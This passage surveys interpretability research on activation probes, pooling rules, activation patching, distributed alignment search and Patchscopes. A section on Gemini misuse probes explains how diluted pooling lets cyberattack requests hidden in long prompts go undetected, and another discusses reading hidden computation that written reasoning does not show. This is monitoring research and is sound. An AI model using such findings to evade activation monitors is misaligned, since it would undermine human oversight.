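If a property runs through a whole text, the choice of pooling rule matters little on average. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The mean and attention-weighted pooling both averaged 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. The best rule, which works with windows of text, averaged 0.780. The averages are close partly because nearly every rule did well on six concepts and no rule beat chance on five others. On the concepts of middling difficulty, the window rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

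Whether taking the maximum across tokens helps depends on what the coordinates mean. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate made the probes worse, but doing so for each sparse-autoencoder feature generally made them better. A feature tends to stand for one thing, so its maximum indicates whether that thing occurred anywhere in the text. A raw coordinate has no such meaning, so taking the maximum mixes unrelated values from different tokens. Sentiment was an exception, apparently because the last token already contained most of the signal and the other tokens added noise.

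Other results on the maximum are mixed. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content, which was harder to detect. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in every comparison. However, the direction had been fitted at the last token and then applied to all the others, so this result is weak evidence about a direction fitted to all tokens from the start.

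Long inputs make the differences much larger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
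|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of several maximum scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention-weighted pooling fails almost as badly as the mean because ordinary tokens so heavily outnumber attack tokens. In an invented example where an attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes about one part in 9,000 to the mean. Even if each attack token gets a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack makes up only a tenth of the weighted average. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem at 22 times the training cost.

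Trained weights also do not always beat a plain average on shorter texts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention-weighted pooling did about as well as the mean on ordinary activations, but worse than the mean on activations re-expressed as similarities to a set of reference examples. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), softmax weights were often concentrated almost entirely on one token of a story. Weights that did not have to sum to one worked best, and the plain average did poorly.

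Averaging seems most useful on text the model has written. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They measured how well similarities between the model's activations matched similarities between the images. The mean over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, better than any single token. The mean over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single prompt tokens. Early prompt tokens cannot attend to later ones, so including them in the average can dilute the result. Among the generated tokens, mixing the first, middle and final thirds scored higher than using any one third, which suggests they held different parts of the content.

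A researcher can also have the model combine the information itself. When training data was limited, Tillman and Mossing's best method was to add a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probe the last token of the extended prompt. Attention then brings the relevant information to that token. But the question can also cause the model to compute something it would not have computed from reading the passage alone.

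### When the probe does the computation

Suppose a linear probe $u$ reads 74 from the activation at position $p$, and another probe $v$ reads 6 at position $q$. A probe on the two activations together can use both sets of weights at once:

$$\hat{y} = u^\top h_p + v^\top h_q = 74 + 6 = 80 .$$

This probe gives the right sum for every pair of elements, including pairs it never saw in training, even if the model never added them. Testing on new pairs therefore cannot show whether the model or the probe did the addition. Control tasks with random labels cannot show this either, because they detect memorising, and this probe computes the sum.

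Most pooling methods allow the same trick. If the model writes the two numbers along different directions, a probe on the mean can read both and multiply by $T$ to get their sum. Attention-weighted pooling with half the weight on each position returns 40, which the probe only has to double. A single maximum score cannot add the two numbers, but Kramár and colleagues' design can because it sums several maxima.

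The safest precaution is to read each position separately. For multi-step arithmetic, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) trained a separate linear probe for each combination of position, layer and variable, so no probe could combine positions. But attention may already have brought 74 and 6 to the same position, where a probe can add them before the model does. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes at the "=" sign in small addition models. Some probes could predict digits of the result at one depth but not in a later layer, and the study concludes that these probes were probably computing part of the result themselves.

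Cases where the model answers wrongly are a better test of whether a probe reads the model's result or computes its own. If the model retrieves 74 and 6 but answers 81, a probe that does its own addition will still return 80, while one that reads the model's result should return 81 or no clear answer.

### Hidden computation across rows of dots

Brauer and colleagues studied a case where the two numbers are at different positions. Each prompt contains a question, some filler, and a place for an immediate answer. The filler is a row of dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet, so it reveals nothing about the computation. They tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with the best filler.

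| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a known fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54 → 72 | – |
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give one letter of an element's name or a capital city's name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations with nonsense variable names | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Scrambled filler helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help at all. The models evidently need positions after the question for further computation. Consistent with this, at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position's attention to the question fell from 15.8 percent to 3 or 4 percent when filler was present, and much of the difference went to the filler.

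To locate the numbers, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and position and looked only at number tokens. In DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the word "Filler:" just before the dots, where it ranked first in 79 percent of the correctly answered examples. The second number was easiest to read at a later dot (58 percent), and the sum at the answer position, near the last layer (88.5 percent). A Jacobian lens gave the same three positions, with accuracies within two percentage points.

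When the models answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the correct sum almost disappeared. With scores combined over the filler positions, the correct sum was among the top two numbers in 22 percent of the examples DeepSeek V3 answered correctly and 2 percent of those it answered wrongly. For Kimi K2, it was 11 percent and 0.7 percent. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models recalled both facts but failed to add them. The logit lens could not have added the numbers itself, because it has no trained weights and reads each position separately. A probe trained on all the filler positions could have done so, and reported the correct sum even when the model had failed to compute it.

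The missing sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model about to write a wrong number is unlikely to rank the right one first in its late layers. It is more informative that both atomic numbers stay readable when the answer is wrong. In DeepSeek V3, they were the top two numbers in 55 percent of wrongly answered examples, compared with 34 percent of correctly answered ones. The share was probably higher for wrong answers because the sum no longer took one of the top two places. On the capital-city questions, by contrast, the city was found less often when the answer was wrong, by 10 percentage points in DeepSeek V3 and 16 in Kimi K2, which suggests that the models sometimes failed to recall it.

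### Transplanting the filler

A transformer caches information about each position, and later positions read it through attention. To test whether DeepSeek V3 uses what it stores at the filler dots, Brauer and colleagues replaced only the cache entries at those dots with entries from another question, a form of activation patching. In 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, the other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the other problem's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave it only 6 percent of the time.

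They also tested individual positions with pairs of atomic-number questions that differed in only one element. With 50 dots, the filler took up 53 positions, and the first number was readable at 12 of them. Transplanting all 53 positions raised the other question's answer by 70 ranks. Transplanting the 12 readable positions raised it by 65 ranks, and transplanting the remaining 41 raised it by 12 ranks. For the second number, the gains were 58 ranks for all positions, 49 for the 16 where it was readable, and 12 for the rest. The logit lens had therefore found the positions that matter most for each number.

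Full swaps were rare here too, at most 7 percent, perhaps partly because the answer position can still attend to the original question. Element names often appear in the same readouts as the numbers, so the positions hold more than the numbers. A transplant moves both the name and the number, so the results don't show which of them the model uses later.

### Reading the filler without labels

Brauer and colleagues built a four-stage pipeline for discovering an unknown number, which is harder than finding a known one. The pipeline requires no training or labelled examples.

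1. Record the activations at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all $N$ examples at that layer and position:

$$r_e(v,\ell,p) = P_e(v \mid \ell,p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e'} P_{e'}(v \mid \ell,p) .$$

3. Add up these differences over layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
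4. Give the list to a language model, the judge, and ask what the model was thinking about. The judge does not see the question or the answer.

The subtraction removes tokens that rank high for every question, such as formatting. It can also remove useful tokens. With counting filler, it sometimes lowered recovery because the digits in the filler were among the numbers sought. The third stage combines readouts rather than activations, so it cannot turn 74 and 6 into 80, although the judge could.

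The next table gives the percentage of correctly answered examples in which the top two candidates included the intermediate. For atomic numbers, the top two had to be exactly the right pair. The judges were two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
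| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The top entries in one list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" and "Np" further down. Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium (Np) has 93, so the judge can use the names to help pick out the right two numbers.

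Three controls test how much of the answer the judge supplies by itself. When the judge received the list from a different example, recovery fell almost to zero, so it was not guessing from the general form of the task. When the researchers kept only the numbers, Sonnet's recovery of both atomic numbers fell from 82.3 to 36.4 percent on DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0 to 73.1 percent on Kimi K2, about the same as without a judge. When they kept the names but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, recovery fell to 39.2 percent on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2 percent on Kimi K2.

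Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects answers from the candidate list rather than generating them. The last control only partly supports this. Its lists did not contain the correct numbers, yet Sonnet still named both in 39 percent of the DeepSeek V3 examples, presumably by working them out from the element names. The no-judge figure is therefore the better measure of whether the activations contain the numbers. On the equations, which have no names to reason from, the judge added almost nothing.

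When the pipeline missed its target, it usually returned another quantity from the same computation. In the equations, the target was a value in the middle of the chain, and when it did not rank first, the next step ranked first instead 67 percent of the time. The method also worked on Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in text. With its written reasoning suppressed, the two atomic numbers took the top two ranks in 80.6 percent of correctly answered examples, without a judge.

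All the targets are numbers, elements or cities, and the method depends on this. For names of several tokens, the no-judge score accepts a matching fragment of at least four letters, so a success does not mean the whole name was in the list. Like the logit lens, the pipeline misses probability distributions and other content that matches no token, as well as computation in the attention patterns. A judge might infer a goal or an intention to deceive from related words, but the study tested neither this nor models trained to hide their computation. The judge's instructions also specified whether to look for one number, two numbers or a thing, which an auditor might not know.

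### Models that reason in vectors

CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) is one method for training a model to replace written reasoning with vectors that do not correspond to any token. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out every step before its answer, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors between a start marker and an end marker, then answers. Training pulls the student's activation just before the answer towards the teacher's. The aim is for the vectors to serve the same function as the written steps.

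Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested this on a task where every step is known. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to compute

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50} .$$

For the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate is $s_2 = 64 \bmod 50 = 14$ and the answer is $s_3 = 43$. Their standard model is a three-layer transformer that produces six vectors before answering.

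On this two-step version, the logit lens gave the correct $s_2$ an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six vectors. Linear probes gave it a probability close to 1 at all six, and at the start marker after the second layer. The model had therefore computed $s_2$ before it produced the first vector. The vectors mostly preserve the result, so this is an example of one value copied to many positions. Probes recovered the last input, $x_3$, at the answer position but not from the vectors.

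Blocking attention shows which copies can reach the answer. When Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to the vectors or either marker, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Restoring access to any one of the first four vectors recovered most of the lost accuracy, but restoring access to a marker did not.

Activation patching gave a narrower result. They changed $x_2$ and then restored the original activation at one position. Restoring the start marker after the second layer recovered every answer. Restoring the first or second vector in earlier layers recovered about 80 and 70 percent of answers, respectively, and restoring any later vector recovered none. This probably differs from the blocking test because patching one vector leaves the wrong value in the others, while blocking prevents the model from reading them. $s_2$ is readable at the last two vectors, but the answer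 does not seem to depend on it there. When they changed $x_3$ instead, restoring the vectors had no effect, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered every answer. The model thus takes $s_2$ from the vectors and $x_3$ directly from the input, and combines them only at the answer.

On three-step problems, both intermediates appeared in the vectors. With four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate was readable, and sometimes the last two. This was still true with 31 steps, and when Liang and Pan varied the number of vectors from 1 to 20 or gave the model more layers.

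They attribute this to how much information about earlier states is lost in the task. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only five different results, so ten different earlier states lead to each of them. States merge like this whenever the multiplier shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. The chance that none of the last three multipliers merges states is $(20/49)^3$, or about 7 percent. The model can therefore often get the answer from a rough summary of the early inputs and the last few steps.

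With a prime modulus such as 41, no nonzero multiplier merges states, so the whole history matters. In this setting, accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate was no longer readable. A second task, which applies a series of arbitrary functions to a state, produced the same contrast when the researchers directly controlled whether the functions merged states. The prime-modulus result is weaker evidence about how successful models store their steps, because these models had largely failed to learn the task.

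The study leaves open whether the early intermediates in long problems are absent or present but unreadable. Its lenses and probes examined each position separately, so they would miss a state that exists only across several vectors. A probe on all six vectors could detect such a state, but if the vectors still held earlier states or inputs, the probe might compute the missing step itself.

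## Activation patching as a test of what the model uses

A trained probe that reads several positions can compute a result the model never computed. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, avoids this problem because its basic form involves no training. It tests whether the model's output depends on the activation, which a readout alone cannot show.

### The procedure

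Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" with "Tokyo", and the same sentence about pizza with "Rome". It may identify the country before the capital. The steps below, recommended in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), would test whether it does.

1. Run the model on the sushi prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the pizza prompt and record the output.
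3. Run the pizza prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the same place. The later layers continue from the replacement.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Tokyo", then repeat for other layers and positions.

The prompts should line up token by token, which is awkward when names differ in token count. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, "Colosseum" takes four tokens, according to *PatchLens*.

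By convention, the sushi run is the clean run and the pizza run the corrupted one. Let $m$ be the logit difference, here the model's score for "Tokyo" minus its score for "Rome", before the softmax. The normalised effect of a patch is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is $(2.5 + 2.0)/(4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75$, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means that the patch left the corrupted logit difference unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean one.

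The effect can be negative or exceed 1, so it is not a true proportion. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched the adjective and verb of film reviews in Pythia-410m and got effects of 1.20 and 1.22 at two neighbouring layers. A mixture of two runs can therefore move the output further than the clean run does.

### The prompt pair contains the hypothesis

Patching tests a hypothesis that the researcher builds into a pair of prompts, and it can detect only information that differs between them. An effect of 0.75 therefore does not reveal what the activation contained.

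Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show that what patching locates depends on how the two prompts differ. Patching from the Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the components that determine which property of the landmark the model recalls. Patching between any of these pairs would miss a component that responds identically to both prompts, however important it is to the answer.

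The sushi and pizza prompts differ in the dish, the country and the answer, so a successful patch could have moved any of the three. To rule out the answer, the researcher could take the activation from "The currency of the country where sushi originated is". If the pizza prompt then produces "Tokyo", the patch did not simply move the source prompt's answer, which was "yen".

The patch could still have moved only "sushi", and the country could have been computed from it in later layers. Similarly, the cache transplants of Brauer and colleagues could have moved either an element's name or its atomic number. Separating the dish from the country requires a patch that changes only part of the activation.

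### Content in more than one place

Models often store the same information at several positions or divide it between them. Whether a single patch detects it then depends on the direction of the patch. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the model needs the original ones. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two directions using logic gates:

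| Arrangement | Denoise one part | Noise one part |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either is enough (OR) | Restores the answer | No effect |
| Two parts, both needed (AND) | No effect | Breaks the answer |

Noising reveals redundant copies only when the researcher replaces all of them together. Adding up the effects of separate patches would miss them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measure how far two effects depart from simple addition. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference with replacement $u$ at one site and $v$ at another, where 0 means that the site keeps its clean value. Their contrast is

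$$T_C = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0) .$$

The contrast is zero if the effects add. In a hypothetical example with two complete copies, the clean logit difference is 4.0. Replacing either copy alone leaves it at 4.0, and replacing both lowers it to −2.0. The contrast is then $-2 - 4 - 4 + 4 = -6$, although neither patch had an effect alone.

If one site feeds the other, an ordinary patch at the earlier site also changes the later one. Measuring $Y(u,0)$ therefore requires an extra run in which the researcher holds the later site at its clean value.

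Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of attention heads that help GPT-2 small predict "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands someone a drink. The earlier heads reduce attention to the repeated name, and the later ones copy the other name to the output. Once the researchers had fixed what each head wrote, the heads' effects on the output were nearly additive. In a typical run, the departure from additivity averaged 2.62 percent of the later head's usual effect, although the largest single value was 17.4 percent. The test did not cover how the earlier heads change what the later ones write.

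Other components can also compensate for a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when a patch disables the usual ones. In one study they cite, these heads compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so the patch showed less than a third of the original head's contribution.

Patching a span of positions can detect content that no single position holds. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of reviews that differed in two words. Patching either word at layer 2 moved the output about half as far as patching the whole layer. But the span has to be smaller than the layer, because if the prompts line up and the researcher replaces every position, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run. The effect is then always 1, whichever positions hold the content.

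The effect of a patch also depends on the layer. Suppose the model forms "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 10, and attention copies it to the final position at layer 15. Patching "sushi" at layer 20 has an effect close to zero, even if a probe can still decode "Japan" there, because the final position already has the old value. The researcher has to patch before layer 15 or include the positions that have already received the value. A sweep over layers would show the effect falling at "sushi" as it rises at the final position.

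### Choosing a measure

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures of a patch's effect, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Accuracy changes only when a patch pushes an answer over a threshold, so it can miss a component that contributes substantially. Probabilities distort the size of an effect, because raising a token's logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on where it started.

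The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that merely damages the model can make "Tokyo" and "Rome" equally likely. In the example above, this would raise the difference from −2.0 to 0 and give an effect of 0.33, even though the patch transferred no information about Japan. Checking the two scores separately helps show whether "Tokyo" rose or "Rome" fell.

Some components also make the correct answer less likely. A patch that leaves them out can appear to recover all of the model's performance with only some of the components that produce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full output distributions, penalises deviations in both directions, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

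Patching usually disturbs the model less than replacing activations with zeros or averages, because patched activations come from real prompts. But it can still combine activations in a way that ordinary text may never produce, such as one position encoding Japan while its neighbours encode pizza. The effects above 1 in Pythia-410m come from such a mixture.

### What a success and a failure license

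If a denoising patch succeeds, we can conclude that the activation is sufficient to move the output for this kind of prompt pair. The activation contained information that differs between the prompts and that later layers can use. If a noising patch succeeds, we can conclude that the model relied on what the patch replaced. Neither result shows that the model holds the information only at the patched location, or that the computation happened there.

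Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. The head is just as necessary, but denoising it alone does not restore the answer.

A failed patch supports a much weaker conclusion, that changing this activation in this direction, with everything else unchanged, did not affect the output. The model may have another copy of the information, the patch may have missed a second part of the representation, a backup component may have compensated, or the patch may have come too late. A failure is more informative if the researcher has also patched the other plausible locations together, tried both directions, and shown that patching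 with the same prompt pair has an effect somewhere in the model.

### Patching part of an activation

To move "Japan" without "sushi", a researcher can confine the patch to a subspace, a set of directions within the activation. If $h_b$ is the activation in the run receiving the patch, $h_s$ the one from the source prompt, and $P$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, the new activation is

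$$h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b) .$$

The activation takes the source's values along the chosen directions and keeps its own everywhere else.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use such patches, which they call interchange interventions, to compare a network with an algorithm. They replace a variable in the algorithm with its value on another input, make the corresponding patch in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score for every variable means that all possible replacements have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

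Their simplest network computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is $p=0, q=1$ and the source is $p=1, q=1$. Replacing $p$ should change the output to "true". Copying the first neuron from the source gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the output stays "false", because each neuron mixes $p$ and $q$. If the researcher first rotates the activation back by 20 degrees, replaces $p$ and restores the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

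In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a spare subspace for activity that the algorithm's variables do not cover. The original version requires choosing the subspace size in advance, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size with an adjustable mask.

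The method can test a variable that no word names. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects, each object a random vector, and output true if both pairs matched or neither did, and false otherwise. They hypothesised that it first computes whether each pair matches. In the first layer, the learned subspaces reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60. When they tested a rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity, the method's accuracy stayed near chance (0.50). They also could not extract that identity from the subspace for the first pair's match, so the network seems to represent the match itself.

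A second experiment, on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, had a different outcome. A subspace matched the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", with an accuracy of 1.00, but the researchers could split it into two parts that identified the individual words with an accuracy of up to 0.98. A patch that seemed to move the relation had moved the two words instead, just as a patch meant to move "Japan" might move "sushi".

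These accuracies were measured on the training data and are the best of three runs, so some overfitting is possible. As a check, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

A learned subspace can also extend over several components. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in GPT-2 that encodes which of the two names in the Mary-and-John task comes first. In layer 8, accuracy was 0 percent for each attention head alone, below 20 percent for the two most important heads together, about 48 percent for the whole attention output, and 70 percent for the residual stream. Patching these heads one at a time would have suggested that none of them held the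 information.

### Dormant pathways

Training a subspace to change the output brings back the danger that the method creates what it finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant: it could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone does not change the output.

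Patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden units to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced $h_3$. The variation in $h_1$ activates $h_2$, a pathway that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find directions for the order of the two names, one in the residual stream and one in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant to the task. In the table, a reduction of 100 percent means the model on average no longer prefers the correct name, and a higher value means it prefers the wrong one.

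| Patch at layer 8 | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, only the part that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the learned MLP direction had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP activation had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. They conclude that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. They consider the residual-stream direction genuine because further experiments on the heads that read it supported its role.

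Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard the 4.2 percent accuracy as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 answers 91.6 percent of these prompts correctly. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The low accuracy also does not explain why one direction had so much more effect than the activation containing it.

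Wu and colleagues then apply the test to the three-unit network, whose output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$. The part of $h_3$'s direction that lies along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The patch formula requires a vector of length one, so this vector must be rescaled first. Without rescaling, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, and the test would reject the unit that carries the signal. With rescaling, the output is 5. The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ leads to the same rescaled vector, so this network is too small for the test to distinguish that direction from $h_3$'s.

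Their stronger, more general argument is that real activations vary partly along directions that the next step ignores, and a useful representation need not avoid those directions. An ignored component is therefore not in itself a sign of error. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" in their small network depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden units makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They argue that such a rotation is less plausible in a transformer, where it would mean mixing an MLP with the residual stream.

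Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how patching part of an activation can have more effect than patching all of it. If the activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. For example, suppose the two runs' activations differ by $(1, 0)$ but the output responds only to the second coordinate. Patching everything has no effect, while patching along one diagonal has an effect of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and patching along the other has an effect of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$.

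They trace much of the excess to the training objective. Distributed alignment search usually rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, which favours directions with exaggerated effects. At the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where patching the whole activation always has an effect of 1, a learned direction had an effect of 3.0. Training directions to match the effect of the whole patch instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A report of a learned direction's effect should therefore also give the effect of patching the whole activation. An excess does not prove that the direction is wrong, since the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also exceeded that of the whole patch.

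Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues, in another experiment, trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer. Training on many pairs and testing on new ones makes it harder for a direction to succeed this way.

### When the map can be anything

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, so it assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, although the underlying theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the linear restriction, a perfect match exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the task the network solves.

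The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable and that different inputs always give different activations. It also assumes that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, each activation then identifies its input. A sufficiently complex map can therefore look up what the algorithm would do with that input and choose an activation that produces the right output, so the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network.

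Their experiments show that training can find such maps. On the Mary-and-John task, non-linear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out examples in randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to this accuracy only after the model was fully trained. The linear restriction therefore helps distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has not.

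The non-linear probe on the Othello network had a similar problem, because it could multiply two variables itself to obtain a disc's colour. A more powerful map finds more, but its success is weaker evidence of what the model uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map may be. The theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompt may still reveal some maps that perform the computation themselves.

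It is unclear how much the linear restriction misses in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. But most searches in language models have used linear maps, which could not have found a non-linear encoding.

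## Having a model describe an activation without extra training

Activation patching requires the researcher to guess an activation's content in advance. In self-description elicitation, the researcher instead copies the activation into an unrelated prompt that invites a description and lets the model continue the text. Kaplan and colleagues used this approach to have Llama repeat a word. Suppose the activation comes from the last word of "the country where sushi originated", and the model then writes "Japan". Because the new prompt doesn't mention sushi, the answer must come from the activation, from what the model already knows, or from both.

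### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, give the general form of the method. A model first processes a source prompt, and the researcher saves the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The same model or another one then processes a target prompt. At position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ of this second run, the researcher makes the replacement

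$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

and lets the remaining layers continue. The mapping $f$ usually leaves the activation unchanged. A trained $f$ can translate between two models, and *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes small adapters trained for this step. The logit lens is the special case in which $f$ changes nothing and $\ell^*$ is the last layer, where the rest of the target prompt no longer has any influence.

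The target prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. One prompt for describing entities is "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio ...". The researcher replaces the activation at the placeholder "x", and the pattern leads the model to write a name and a short description.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt of this type on the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna-13B and got a different description at almost every early layer.

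| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
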